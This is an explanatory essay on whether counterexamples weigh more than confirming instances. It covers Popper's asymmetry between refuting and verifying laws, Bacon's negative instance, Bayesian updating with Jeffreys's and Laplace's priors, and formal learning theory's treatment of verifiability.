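# Counterexamples, confirming instances and Popper's falsificationism

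## What it means for a counterexample to count for more

A general statement such as "all swans are white" covers more cases than anyone has examined, so no number of white swans can show that it is true, though a single black swan shows that it is false. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) based his account of science on this difference. In his view, called falsificationism, scientists learn by trying to refute their theories, and favourable cases do not prove a theory or even make it probable. Confirmation theory starts from the opposite conviction, that evidence can support a hypothesis to a greater or lesser degree. The philosophers Hájek and Joyce write in *Confirmation* that the theory's central task is to understand how a datum can support a hypothesis that it does not logically entail.

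The swan example falls well short of showing that contrary cases simply matter more than favourable ones. Most people draw that conclusion when they first encounter the example, and it may be right.

### Laws, rules and four counts

Ravens are the stock example in this literature. "All ravens are black" is a strict law, which is a universal statement of the form "all A are B". A single A that is not B makes it false. "Ravens are mostly black" is a rule with exceptions. A few ravens of other colors don't make it false, and people judge it by how reliable it is. In both cases, a black raven is a confirming instance and a white raven is a counterexample.

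Crows and doves are neither, but they turn up in any sample of birds, and some ways of grading a rule make use of them. So it helps to count everything. Suppose a birdwatcher writes down 200 birds, with A standing for "raven" and B for "black":

| | Black (B) | Not black |
|---|---|---|
| Raven (A) | a = 48 | c = 2 |
| Not a raven | b = 30 | d = 120 |

The number of counterexamples is c. The strict law means that c would be zero in a count of every bird that ever lives. Here c is 2 after 200 birds, so the law is false. The rule with exceptions does rather well on the same record, since 48 of the 50 ravens were black, making a/(a + c) 96%.

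### Three questions in one phrase

Suppose one birdwatcher has seen five ravens, all of them black, and another has seen 10,000 black ravens and one white one. The first has better evidence for the statement "all ravens are black", because for all she knows it may be true, while the second knows it is false. But the second has much better evidence that "ravens are mostly black", because five birds are a very small sample and one white raven among 10,000 black ones hardly counts against that statement.

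So the claim that counterexamples "count for more" needs sorting out before anyone can assess it. It runs together three questions:

1. Can a case prove or refute a strict law?
2. How far does a case move the probability of a strict law?
3. How far does a case change the grade of a rule with exceptions?

The first sense is logical, and Popper's argument starts from it. A white raven contradicts "all ravens are black", whereas a black raven is compatible with the law being true or false.

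Answering the first question does not settle the second. Someone who is unsure whether all ravens are black may reasonably grow more confident with each black raven she sees, although none of them proves that all ravens are black. Her confidence could rise a great deal in some circumstances and very little in others, and the logic of "all" does not determine how much.

The logical difference doesn't matter to the third question, because no single bird refutes the rule. The simplest grade is the proportion a/(a + c), where a is the number of confirming instances and c the number of counterexamples. In the earlier sample of 48 black ravens and 2 white ones, one more black raven raises the grade from 96% to 49/51, about 96.1%, while one more white raven lowers it to 48/51, about 94.1%. The counterexample moves the grade 24 times as far as the confirming instance does because the sample has 24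 times as many black ravens as white ones. With n ravens in the sample, a confirming instance raises the proportion by c/(n(n + 1)) and a counterexample lowers it by a/(n(n + 1)), so whichever kind of case has been rarer so far has the larger effect. At 25 black and 25 white the two effects are equal, and for a rule that most ravens break, the confirming instance moves the grade further. Other grades behave differently, and which one to prefer is in dispute.

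The answers can therefore come apart. Someone could hold that one case refutes a law and none proves it, that black ravens nevertheless raise its probability, and that contrary cases have no special standing where a rule allows exceptions. Nothing in the first of these positions forces the other two, or rules them out. (How people do in fact weigh favourable and contrary cases, which psychologists have studied by experiment, is separate again.)

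### The problem of induction

Doubt about whether confirming instances support a law has a long history under the name of the problem of induction. In enumerative induction, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes it, a person who has observed a number of As that are B, and no A that is not B, infers that all As are B, provided the evidence is ample and varied enough. The inference is not logically valid, since some unobserved As may not be B. Any inference whose conclusion goes beyond its premises runs this risk, and science could hardly do without such inferences, but a sceptic can ask for a reason to trust them. Appealing to the uniformity of nature is circular, because the grounds for believing in uniformity are that nature has been uniform so far, and extending that to unobserved cases takes another inference of the same kind. Philosophers usually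 credit this circle to David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), although debate about induction is older than Hume, and hardly anyone before the twentieth century read him as having set such a problem.

If the sceptic is right, ten thousand black ravens would not prove that all ravens are black, or even give any reason to expect the next one to be black. Popper was content to do without induction. Hájek and Joyce answer that this gives up too much, because a person who denies all such support can no longer justifiably infer from her own mind that other people have minds, or infer anything about her past from her apparent memories. This argument from consequences shows what the sceptic has to give up, but it does not remove the circularity in justifying induction.

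### Raising a probability and making something probable

Those who do accept degrees of support usually measure them with probabilities. The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before a given piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior probability is its probability afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, that is, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% makes odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

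**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio, P(E | H)/P(E | not-H), is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. By the definition of conditional probability, the posterior probability of H is P(H) × P(E | H)/P(E), and that of not-H is P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)/P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E), so the posterior odds of H are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

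Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test is positive for 99% of those who have it and 2% of those who do not. A randomly chosen person tests positive. The prior odds of disease were 1 to 999, and the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.02, or 49.5. The posterior odds are therefore 49.5 to 999, roughly 1 to 20, and the probability of disease is a little under 5%.

The positive result has made the disease nearly fifty times as probable as before, but the person is still very probably healthy. Hájek and Joyce, who use a positive AIDS test as their example, distinguish two senses of "confirms". Evidence confirms a hypothesis *incrementally* if it raises the hypothesis's probability, and *absolutely* if the probability given that evidence is above some high threshold. Neither implies the other. A hypothesis that falls from 99% to 95% after a bad result is still highly probable, even though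 the result was evidence against it. Even specialists can easily confuse the two senses. Rudolf Carnap accused Carl Hempel, another pioneer of modern confirmation theory, of doing so.

This distinction matters for ravens. A report of one black raven plausibly raises the probability of "all ravens are black", but it is implausible that it makes the law probable. So a critic who argues that confirming instances never make a strict law probable has not yet shown that they fail to raise its probability. Nor does the law's probability have to become high just because a defender of induction shows that each black raven raises it. The final probability depends on the prior as well as the evidence. If the disease in the example had affected one person in ten, the same test result would have left the odds at 49.5 to 9, a probability of about 85%.

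Bayes' rule applies the same formula to favourable and contrary evidence. If contrary cases weigh more, the extra weight must come from the numbers put into the formula, above all from how probable each kind of case is if the law is true and if it is false.

### Bacon's negative instance

The idea that contrary cases deserve special weight is much older than Popper. In *The New Organon* (1620, Book I, aphorism 46), the English philosopher Francis Bacon complains that people who have adopted an opinion bend everything else to support it. They overlook or despise contrary instances, or dismiss them by drawing some distinction. He illustrates this with an old story about a man in a temple, whom Cicero identifies as Diagoras the Atheist. The man's companions showed him pictures of people who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck, and asked whether he now admitted the gods' power. He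 asked where he could see the pictures of those who had made their vows and drowned.

The story fits the four counts if A is "made a vow" and B is "survived". The pictures record a, and Diagoras asks about c. He could also have asked about the sailors who made no vow, b and d. If three-quarters of the sailors who vowed survived, and so did three-quarters of those who didn't, the vows made no difference, however many drowned. Donaldson (2016), in *Francis Bacon's comments on the power of negative observations*, reads the passage as illustrating why causal inferences require comparisons, a slightly broader lesson than Bacon's own.

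Bacon ends the aphorism by saying that the human intellect is moved more by affirmatives than by negatives, when it ought to be equally open to both. He adds that the negative instance nevertheless has the greater force in establishing an axiom, by which he means any general statement about nature, from those barely above plain experience up to the most general. These claims seem slightly at odds but are probably compatible, since Bacon can ask people to notice both kinds of case equally and still think that a negative one, once noticed, settles more. The James Lind Library, a website on the history of fair tests in medicine, introduces its extract from Bacon's *Novum organum scientiarum* with only the first claim, crediting him with the view that positive and negative results deserve equal weight.

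How much more a counterexample counts depends partly on how one translates the last sentence. The Latin, in the Logic Museum's *Book I Preface, followed by aphorisms 1-68*, is "in omni axiomate vero constituendo, major est vis instantiae negativae". The familiar English version, by Spedding, Ellis and Heath, gives the negative instance the greater force "in the establishment of any true axiom". Donaldson objects that this is imprecise and obscures the point. He thinks Bacon means the weight of negative instances in deciding whether an axiom is true or false, and he translates the phrase as "in determining the truth of any axiom". He also praises the first English translation, of 1676, which omits "true" and has only "in constituting every Axiom". More recent translators have kept the word. Lisa Jardine and Michael Silverthorne write "the formation of any true axiom" in the Cambridge edition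 of Bacon's *The New Organon*, and Jonathan Bennett also refers to establishing a true axiom in his modern-English version (2005).

The Latin is ambiguous. *Vero* can be an adjective, so that the phrase concerns establishing every true axiom, or establishing every axiom as true, but it can also be a particle meaning "indeed". Still, Donaldson is right to find the passage odd, because a true strict law has no counterexamples, and it is unclear how a negative instance could help establish one. Either Bacon means testing an axiom whose truth is still in doubt, as Donaldson thinks, or the negative instances are cases that eliminate the true axiom's rivals.

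Aphorism 105 gives some support to the second reading. Bacon calls induction by simple enumeration childish there, because it usually rests on too few facts, and only those nearest to hand, and its conclusions are "exposed to peril from a contradictory instance". Elsewhere he says that relying on it is as if the prophet Samuel had settled for the sons of Jesse he saw in the house and never asked about David, who was out in the field. Bacon's own induction begins with "rejections and exclusions" and reaches a conclusion on the affirmative instances only after a sufficient number of negatives. It relies mainly on negatives, but it ends by establishing an axiom. In aphorism 106 he adds that an axiom wider than the cases it came from should be confirmed by new particulars that it points to, so favourable cases matter too. He also doesn't want people to abandon an axiom at the first contrary case.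 In aphorism 25 he says it would be truer to amend the axiom than to rescue it with a frivolous distinction.

Donaldson sees Bacon as a forerunner of Popper but grants that Bacon's claim is weaker. Bacon trusted that enough exclusions would lead to a true axiom, but he gave no justification for that step. In a 1926 address for the tercentenary of Bacon's death, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad called the missing justification a skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic, one "which Bacon never suspected and Hume first exposed to view". Popper kept Bacon's use of exclusions but gave up the inference from them to a true axiom.

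## Popper's asymmetry between refuting and verifying a law

Popper held that exclusions of Bacon's kind need no justification beyond deductive logic. He gives the argument in one paragraph of section 6 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959; first published in German in 1934), while discussing how to separate science from metaphysics. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna, had tried to separate them by demanding that experience be able to verify any genuine statement conclusively. Scientific laws fail that demand, since nobody can inspect every case. Moritz Schlick, the group's leader, accepted this and held that laws are not genuine statements but prescriptions for forming statements. Popper thought that a standard that excluded physics along with metaphysics must be wrong. He proposed that a statement belongs to empirical science if experience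 could refute it, whether or not experience could also verify it.

### The argument of section 6

The proposal relies on a difference between refuting and verifying, which Popper derives from three premises:

1. No collection of singular statements (statements about particular things at particular places and times) implies a strict law.
2. Singular statements can contradict a strict law.
3. If a law implies a statement p, and p is false, then the law is false. Logicians call this form of inference *modus tollens*.

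So a person can argue deductively from observed cases to the falsity of a law, but never to its truth.

Premise 1 holds only because the law is strict. "All the ravens at the Tower of London are black" is also a general statement, but someone could check each bird. Popper calls such statements numerically universal and regards them as a kind of singular statement. He admits that no argument can settle whether the laws of science are strict or numerical, and he adopts the strict reading as a useful convention.

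A law on its own implies nothing observable. "All swans are white" and "all swans are black" do not contradict each other, since both would be true if there were no swans. A prediction also requires a fact about a particular place. Let L be the law "all ravens are black", r the statement "the bird in this tree is a raven", and p the statement "the bird in this tree is black". L and r together imply p. If the bird is a white raven, r is true and p is false, so L is false. If it is a black raven, r and p are both true, but nothing follows about L, because there may be a white raven in the next tree.

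In the formula Popper gives in section 18, t stands for a theory together with everything else used to derive the prediction. Strictly speaking, then, a failed prediction refutes the whole set, including any auxiliary assumptions. This complication matters far more in physics than in observing birds.

By itself, the law that all ravens are black implies conditionals such as "if the bird in this tree is a raven, it is black". Popper refuses to count the truth of such a conditional as a test of the law. Every place without a swan satisfies both "if there is a swan here, it is white" and "if there is a swan here, it is black", and most of the universe has no swans in it. If these counted, "all swans are white" and "all swans are black" would both have countless verifications.

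### Statements that reverse the asymmetry or lack it

The asymmetry comes from the word "all", and it reverses in claims that say "there is" instead. One black swan verifies "there is a black swan", but no number of white swans refutes it, since a black one may live where nobody has looked.

Popper seems inconsistent about the source of the asymmetry. In section 6 he traces it to the logical form of laws. In section 15 he writes that the logical relations between universal and existential ("there is") statements are symmetrical, and that only his criterion for separating science from metaphysics produces an asymmetry. In a note to the English edition, he says the word "only" should not be taken too seriously. He explains that once scientists use singular statements as their tests, they can refute universal statements but not verify them, and verify existential statements but not refute them.

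Both remarks seem right. Universal and existential statements mirror each other, and within each kind refuting and verifying differ. It follows that counterexamples have a logical advantage over confirming instances when the statement is a law, but not in general. For someone searching for a new element or a lost species, a confirming instance settles the matter.

Popper counts isolated existential statements as metaphysical, because no experience could refute them. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, written mostly in the 1950s, Popper (1983) gives as an example the claim that some ceremony, performed exactly, makes the devil appear. A failed performance would not refute this claim, because someone may have left out an essential detail. But existential statements can become testable as parts of a theory. Attempts to find element 72, hafnium, failed until Niels Bohr predicted several of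 its properties from his theory of the atom, and chemists then knew what to look for.

Some statements combine both forms, and then no finite set of cases need settle them either way. "Every metal has a solvent" is one of these:

| Statement | Can finitely many cases verify it? | Can finitely many cases refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| All swans are white | No | Yes |
| There is a black swan | Yes | No |
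| There is a black swan on this pond now | Yes | Yes |
| Every metal has a solvent | No | No |

A metal that has resisted a thousand liquids may dissolve in the next one, so failures do not refute the statement that every metal has a solvent. Successes do not verify it either, because finding a solvent for gold leaves the other metals untested. (If there were a fixed list of metals, finding a solvent for each would be enough.) Popper thought that critics had made too much of such cases. "After every toss that lands heads, the next lands tails" also has the form "for every x there is a y", but two heads in a row refute it. The statement about metals cannot be refuted because it sets no limit on how many liquids must be tried before a solvent is found.

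Popper ran into the same difficulty with probabilities, and this bears directly on rules with exceptions. Suppose a physicist estimates that a coin lands heads half the time. Even if every recorded toss lands heads, the record does not contradict the estimate, which gives any finite run of heads some small probability. No finite record proves the estimate either. Physicists do reject such estimates in practice, and Popper concedes that the empirical use of statements nobody can refute looks like "a fatal blow" to his ideas on method. He proposes treating very improbable events as if the hypothesis had ruled them out, but he then has to ask where "very improbable" begins.

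If the population of ravens is open-ended, no finite run of white ravens can contradict "Ravens are mostly black", nor can a finite run of black ones imply it. Such a rule has no logical asymmetry between refutation and verification, so any extra weight for counterexamples has to come from a source other than that asymmetry.

### Accepting a contrary case

Premise 2 requires singular statements that can contradict a law. Popper calls them basic statements, and they have the form "there is a so-and-so at place k". "There is a white raven in this tree" is a basic statement, but "there is no raven in this tree" is not, because it contradicts no strict law about ravens. The event that a basic statement reports must also be observable, so that other people can test the report.

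A law is falsifiable if some possible basic statement contradicts it, and that statement need not be true. Popper's example is a report that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in Vienna's Volksgarten between 10 and 11 a.m. on 16 May 1934. The report is false, he says, but it could have been true, so "all swans are white" is falsifiable. Someone who insists that whiteness is essential to swans, so that no black bird can be one, makes the statement irrefutable. Popper would ask her to describe in advance at least some observations that would make her give it up.

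To refute a law, investigators have to accept a basic statement as true, and no rule of logic determines when they should. Each basic statement has further consequences that they could test, so testing has no natural end. In Popper's account, they stop for the time being at statements that are easy to test and on which they are likely to agree. He holds that seeing a white raven may cause someone to accept the statement that there is one, but doesn't justify the statement, any more than thumping the table would. He compares the decision to accept a basic statement with a jury's verdict. The jury answers a question of fact under rules meant to bring out the truth, and the court acts on the answer, though it may be wrong and a later court may overturn it.

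Popper held that scientists should take a law as falsified only when they discover a reproducible effect that contradicts it, not when they have a few stray contrary reports. For example, between 1921 and 1926 the physicist Dayton Miller obtained a positive result from the Michelson experiment on Mount Wilson, although earlier trials, including his own, had been negative. Later tests were negative again, and physicists attributed Miller's result to unknown sources of error.

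A reproducible effect is general, so Popper requires a "falsifying hypothesis", a low-level statement that describes the effect and has itself withstood tests. This hypothesis can be very modest. He says that a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, which anyone can go and check, would be enough to refute "all ravens are black". The biologist J. H. Woodger asked him how many times an effect has to recur before it counts as reproducible. Popper answered that in some cases it need not recur even once. A visitor who hears that the ravens have died can still question witnesses and look at documents.

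The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* goes slightly further, stating that for Popper a single counter-instance is never enough to refute a law in practice. Popper's answer to Woodger suggests that whether others can check a contrary case matters more than how many such cases there are. One well-documented white raven that others can check would count more against the law than a dozen sightings that nobody can follow up.

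### Refuting a law and verifying its negation

Section 22 of *Realism and the Aim of Science* collects the objections to the asymmetry. One is that the distinction between refuting and verifying is merely verbal. Refuting "all swans are white" means verifying "there is a swan that is not white", so on this view every refutation is also a verification, and anything that makes one difficult makes the other equally difficult.

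Popper accepts the symmetry that the critics describe between a statement and its negation as trivially true, but denies that it affects the asymmetry between a law and the cases that bear on it. Positive and negative numbers also mirror each other, he points out, but only positive numbers have real square roots. Renaming a refutation does not enable anyone to derive a law from cases.

He adds that laws are logically stronger than statements about their instances. If there are any swans, "all swans are white" implies that this particular swan is white, which implies that there is a white swan, and neither implication holds in reverse. Because laws are so strong, they can help explain particular events, whereas "there is a white swan" explains almost nothing. Scientists therefore look for laws, so the statements they most want to test are ones they can refute but not verify. The asymmetry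 is important for science because of what scientists want to test, which is not a matter of logic.

The objection does succeed against a cruder view, that science consists only of rejections. Anyone who rejects the law that all swans are white because of a black swan has accepted that a black swan exists. Popper grants that such existential statements belong to science when an accepted basic statement implies them, but they interest him only because they rule out a law.

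### Mistaken reports

A refutation is only as reliable as the observation report it depends on. An observer who reports a black swan, for example, may have seen a cormorant. Critics concluded from this that refuting a law is no more certain than verifying one.

Popper answers that a finite set of basic statements, if true, may refute a law but can never verify one. Uncertainty about the statements affects both refutation and verification, but better observation could not make verification possible, because even someone who knew for certain that every statement was true could not derive the law from them.

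He also argues that accepting an observation report can commit a person to rejecting a theory, but not to accepting one as true. Anyone who accepts that a planet is farther from the sun than it was a month ago must give up the theory that all planets move in circles centred on the sun. She may later withdraw the report, but she cannot accept both.

Popper's asymmetry seems unanswerable as a point of logic, but it establishes less than people sometimes think. A law and a report of a counterexample to it cannot both be true, but logic does not settle which to give up. Someone with a great deal of evidence for the law and one odd sighting against it might reasonably doubt the sighting. Popper's own treatment of stray reports allows for this.

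### Whether refutation needs induction

In a 2002 essay in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that falsification relies on the induction Popper had rejected. To use a black swan against a law, McGinn writes, we need to know that it is a swan. This involves its anatomy, evolutionary history and future behaviour, which we judge by generalising from earlier swans. He adds that we use induction when we expect a refutation to be repeatable. If two chemicals fail to react as a theory predicts, for example, chemists expect them to fail again. McGinn foresees the reply that "this is a black swan" is only a conjecture. In that case, he says, the law and the observation are both conjectures, and their inconsistency gives no reason to reject the law in particular.

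In a comment on the blog post *Colin McGinn on Popper* (2013), Michael Kennedy defends Popper against McGinn. He replies that one of the two conjectures is a generalisation and the other a singular observation, and that people accept the observation by agreement among themselves, without inductive inference. He regards repeating an experiment as a further attempt to refute both the theory and the earlier result.

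The part of McGinn's objection about the future is weaker than it looks. A strict law covers all times, so if the chemicals really failed to react once, under exactly the conditions the law describes, the law is false even if they react on every later occasion. Chemists repeat the experiment to find out whether the first failure was genuine.

McGinn's point about identifying the swan is harder to answer. Popper agrees that even basic statements go beyond what anyone experiences, and agreement among observers is not obviously a reason to think the observers are right. If nothing supports the report of the swan, nothing supports the conclusion that the law is false, and a scientist who drops the law has only made a choice. Popper could reply that the report has itself survived tests, but that helps only if surviving tests is some reason to believe a statement. So McGinn has a good case against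 doing science entirely without induction. But the asymmetry requires only that cases cannot verify a law, and he has not shown that they can.

(He also illustrates the equivalence of refuting and verifying by going to look whether Jones is in the next room. A single look can settle that statement either way, so it is not the kind of statement for which Popper claimed an asymmetry.)

### An exact version from learning theory

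Formal learning theory, which studies what methods of inquiry can and cannot achieve, makes the asymmetry more precise. Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly's *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017) begins with a set of possible worlds and the information an inquirer could receive in each. For ravens, a world can be an endless sequence of colours, in the order an observer would meet the birds. After she has seen n ravens, her information is consistent with every sequence that starts with the n colours she has seen.

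A method takes the information so far and returns a conclusion. It verifies a hypothesis H if it never returns a false conclusion and, whenever H is true, eventually concludes that H. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if some method verifies it, *refutable* if its negation is verifiable, and *decidable* if it is both.

A method that must never be wrong can conclude a hypothesis H only when the information rules out every world in which H is false. H is therefore verifiable exactly when, in every world where H is true, we eventually receive information that implies H. Mathematicians call a set of worlds with this property open, and Genin and Kelly state as a theorem that the verifiable hypotheses are the open ones.

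"All ravens are black" is true in only one world, the sequence in which every raven is black. Even after a million black ravens, the information allows the next to be white, so the law is not verifiable. In any world where the law is false, a non-black raven eventually appears, and from then on the information implies that the law is false, so it is refutable. "The third raven is black" is decidable, because its truth or falsity is known after three ravens. This assumes that the observer's reports are correct, so the theorem makes Popper's conditional claim exact but does not settle the dispute over mistaken reports.

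Genin and Kelly note that a ban on error is too strict for learning that goes beyond the information. Learning theorists therefore also study what a method can achieve *in the limit*, where it may be wrong for a while as long as it eventually settles on the right answer. By this standard, a method can decide the strict law by giving the answer "all black" until a non-black raven appears, and "not all black" ever after. In every possible world it is right from some point on, and it changes its answer at most once. The same method decides whether there is a non-black raven, so the difference between verifying and refuting disappears for these two statements. However, as long as the answer is "all black", nobody can tell whether it will change.

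This method ignores how many black ravens have been observed. A more cautious method might require a hundred of them before giving the answer "all black", and it would also be right in the limit. Success in the limit therefore does not determine how much a confirming instance should count.

Mixed statements, such as "every metal has a solvent", behave differently. Suppose that the list of metals, alloys included, has no end, and that chemists eventually try every liquid on every metal. At each stage, a method selects the first metal on the list that still has no known solvent. If some metal has no solvent, the method eventually settles on the first such metal. If every metal has one, the selection never stops changing. In this sense the statement is refutable in the limit.

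The statement that every metal has a solvent is not verifiable in the limit. Suppose a method settles on the statement exactly when it is true. As long as no solvent for the first metal turns up, the method must eventually drop the statement, because otherwise it would settle on a falsehood if that metal had none. Suppose a solvent turns up only after that, and the same happens with the second metal, the third and so on. Every metal then has a solvent, but the method drops the true statement infinitely often and so never settles on it. The asymmetry between refuting and verifying, which disappears in the limit for simple laws, therefore returns for statements of this more complex form.

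Another version applies to random samples, where any test has some chance of error. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that a hypothesis is statistically verifiable if a sequence of tests converges on it when it is true, while keeping the chance of error within some bound. Such a hypothesis need not be refutable. Again, the verifiable hypotheses are the open ones, which here means roughly that a hypothesis true of one distribution is also true of all sufficiently similar ones.

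By this standard, a rule with exceptions can be verifiable but not refutable, the reverse of a strict law. Let "ravens are mostly black" mean that more than half of them are. If the true proportion is 60%, every proportion close to it is also above half, so random sampling can verify the rule. But the rule is not refutable, because if exactly half of all ravens are black, there are proportions above half as close to the true one as you like. The asymmetry depends entirely on this case, since sampling could refute the rule at 40% as surely as it could verify it at 60%. If "mostly" meant "at least half", the rule would be refutable but not verifiable.

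### What the argument leaves open

Section 6 covers whether a case can prove or refute a strict law, but not degrees of support. Deductively, a law with five black ravens as confirming instances is in the same position as one with ten thousand, since nobody has refuted either. Popper wanted to distinguish them by their corroboration, meaning a theory's record of surviving severe tests, but his three premises do not supply that notion.

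The asymmetry does not support Popper's denial that favourable cases make a law probable. He argues for that separately in the book's opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, where he maintains that induction is just as hard to justify when it concludes only that a law is probable. He also claims that strict laws have probability zero. A person can accept the asymmetry and reject both arguments.

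## How far one case moves the probability of a strict law

How far a black or white raven should shift someone's confidence that all ravens are black depends on the law's prior probability and on what ravens would be like if the law were false. Popper's asymmetry does not determine the size of the shift. In 1924 Jean Nicod called an F that is G favourable to the law that F entails G, and an F that is not G unfavourable (quoted in Crupi 2013, *Confirmation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His remark gives only the direction of each shift.

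### A law at even odds

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, made a definite assumption about both in 1939. Lee and Pawitan (2020), in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, apply his model to the question whether the sun will always rise, but it works equally well for ravens. Let θ be the share of all ravens that are black. If the law is true, θ is 1, and Jeffreys would give this a prior of 1/2. He would spread the other half evenly over the values of θ below 1, so that if the law is false, any such share is as likely as any other. The model assumes that each raven is a fresh random draw and that every report of a raven's colour is correct.

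If the law is true, n ravens in a row are certain to be black. If a share θ of ravens is black, the probability of such a run is θⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of θ from 0 to 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore n + 1. Since the prior odds were even, the law's posterior odds are n + 1 to 1 and its probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

| Black ravens so far, and no others | Odds on the law | Probability of the law | Gain from the latest raven |
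|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 10 | 11 to 1 | 91.7% | 0.76 points |
| 100 | 101 to 1 | 99.02% | 0.0097 points |
| 1,000 | 1,001 to 1 | 99.90% | 0.0001 points |

The nth black raven multiplies the law's odds by (n + 1)/n, so the first doubles them and the hundredth raises them by 1%. A white raven has probability 0 if the law is true, so its likelihood ratio is 0, and it reduces the law's probability to 0 however many black ravens came before it. Later black ravens cannot raise the probability again, because multiplying odds of 0 by any number gives 0.

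A different prior changes the figures but not the pattern. Someone who initially gives the law a probability of 1 in 1,000 has prior odds of 1 to 999 and needs 998 black ravens to reach even odds.

### Why the returns diminish

When a law implies a piece of evidence, Bayes' rule divides the law's probability by the probability of that evidence, so a black raven that everyone expected raises the law's probability very little. After 99 black ravens, hypotheses on which most ravens are white have almost no probability left. The remaining rivals to the law are mostly hypotheses on which nearly all ravens are black, and on those the hundredth raven is almost as likely to be black as it is under the law.

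Lee and Pawitan use confidence intervals to show how slowly observing black ravens rules out the hypothesis that nearly all, but not all, ravens are black. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. If ten observed ravens are all black, the interval for θ, the proportion of ravens that are black, runs from 0.69 to 1, so the observations are compatible with nearly a third of ravens being some other colour. After 1,000 black ravens, the interval runs from 0.996 to 1, which is still compatible with one exception in 250.

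With other rivals the returns need not diminish in this way. Suppose the only alternative to the law is that exactly half of all ravens are black. Each black raven then doubles the odds, and ten of them take the odds to 1,024 to 1, compared with 11 to 1 in Jeffreys's model. Or suppose we somehow know that if the law is false, at least a tenth of ravens are not black. Each black raven then multiplies the odds by at least 10/9, and after a hundred of them the odds are above 37,000 to 1, compared with 101 to 1. (The gains in probability do shrink eventually in every case, since a probability cannot go above 1.)

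So the hundredth black raven is weak evidence for the strict law because of near-laws such as "all ravens are black except one in a million". Jeffreys's even spread includes these near-laws, which seems right for the colour of birds, because albinos turn up in many species. For the melting point of a pure metal, it seems to give near-laws far too much weight. A chemist who has carefully measured a few samples gives little thought to the possibility that one in a million melts at a quite different temperature.

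### The next raven

Many people care less about the law than about the next case. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, writing in 1814, started from an even spread over all values of θ and gave no special weight to θ = 1. After a confirming instances and c counterexamples, the probability that the next A is B is then

**(a + 1)/(a + c + 2)**

For the earlier sample of 48 black ravens and 2 white ones, this gives 49/52, or 94.2%, slightly below the observed share of 96%. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took the world to be about 6,000 years old, which means about 2,190,000 sunrises without a failure, so the rule gives a probability of 0.9999995 that the sun will rise tomorrow.

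After 99 black ravens and no others, the probability that the next one is black is 100/101. If the 100th raven is black, the probability for the one after it rises to 101/102, a gain of 1/10,302. If the 100th is white, the probability falls to 100/102, a loss of 100/10,302, so the counterexample moves it a hundred times as far as the confirming instance.

The fraction 100/101 also appeared in Jeffreys's model, as the probability of the law itself after 99 black ravens, but that is a coincidence of two different priors. Jeffreys's probability that the next raven is black is 1 − 1/101², or 10,200/10,201, which is higher than Laplace's because it includes the chance that the law is true.

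### The balance of expected changes

A loss a hundred times the size of the gain looks like strong support for the view that counterexamples count for more. But by Laplace's rule the birdwatcher also thinks a white raven a hundred times less likely than a black one. Before she looks, her expected gain and her expected loss are

**100/101 × 1/10,302 = 1/101 × 100/10,302**

and they cancel exactly. This holds for any hypothesis H and any evidence E. Either H is true and E occurs, or H is true and E does not, so

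**P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)**

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible posterior probabilities, each weighted by how likely it is to occur. The expected posterior therefore equals the prior. If a birdwatcher expected that the next raven would, on balance, lower her confidence, she would already have a reason to lower it.

Rearranging the equation shows that the loss from the unfavourable result, divided by the gain from the favourable one, equals the odds on the favourable result. This also holds for strict laws. After 99 black ravens in Jeffreys's model, a white raven lowers the law's probability from 100/101 to 0, while a black one raises it by 1/10,302. The loss is 10,200 times the gain, which matches the odds of 10,200 to 1 that the next raven is black.

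Counterexamples therefore count for more than confirming instances when people already have good reason to believe the law, and they do so in exact proportion to how much less likely they are. When a law is far-fetched, a confirming instance changes its probability more than a counterexample does. Suppose a stranger says he can name any card drawn from a shuffled pack, and you put the probability that he always gets it right at 1 in 1,000. Otherwise he is guessing, with a 1 in 52 chance each time. A wrong answer lowers the probability of his law from 0.1% to 0. A right answer raises it to nearly 5%, a change about 48 times as large.

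Despite the balance, only a wrong answer can settle the matter for good, assuming that nobody misread the card. A wrong answer also always has the more drastic effect on the odds, since it multiplies them by zero. But this finality is the same logical asymmetry as before, and it gives no reason to expect that looking at more cases will lower the law's probability on balance.

### Laws that start at zero

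All of this assumes that the law starts with some probability above 0. If its prior is 0, its probability stays at 0 whatever the likelihood ratio and however many confirming instances there are. Popper thought that every strict law about an infinite universe has a prior of 0.

Laplace's even spread has the same consequence. After n black ravens, the probability that the next m are all black is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls towards 0 as m grows. After 99 black ravens, the probability is 50% for the next 100 and 1% for the next 9,900. According to Lee and Pawitan, the philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that the law "the sun rises forever" keeps probability 0 after any number of sunrises. Even in a finite population of a million ravens, the law that all of them are black has a probability of only about 0.01% after 99 black ones.

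Lee and Pawitan explain the result with an idea from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who read an even spread of probability as the state of knowledge of someone who has already seen one success and one failure. On that reading, Laplace's birdwatcher starts as if she had already seen one black raven and one white one. These two imaginary birds account for the 2 in the denominator of his rule, and the white one refutes the law before she makes any real observations.

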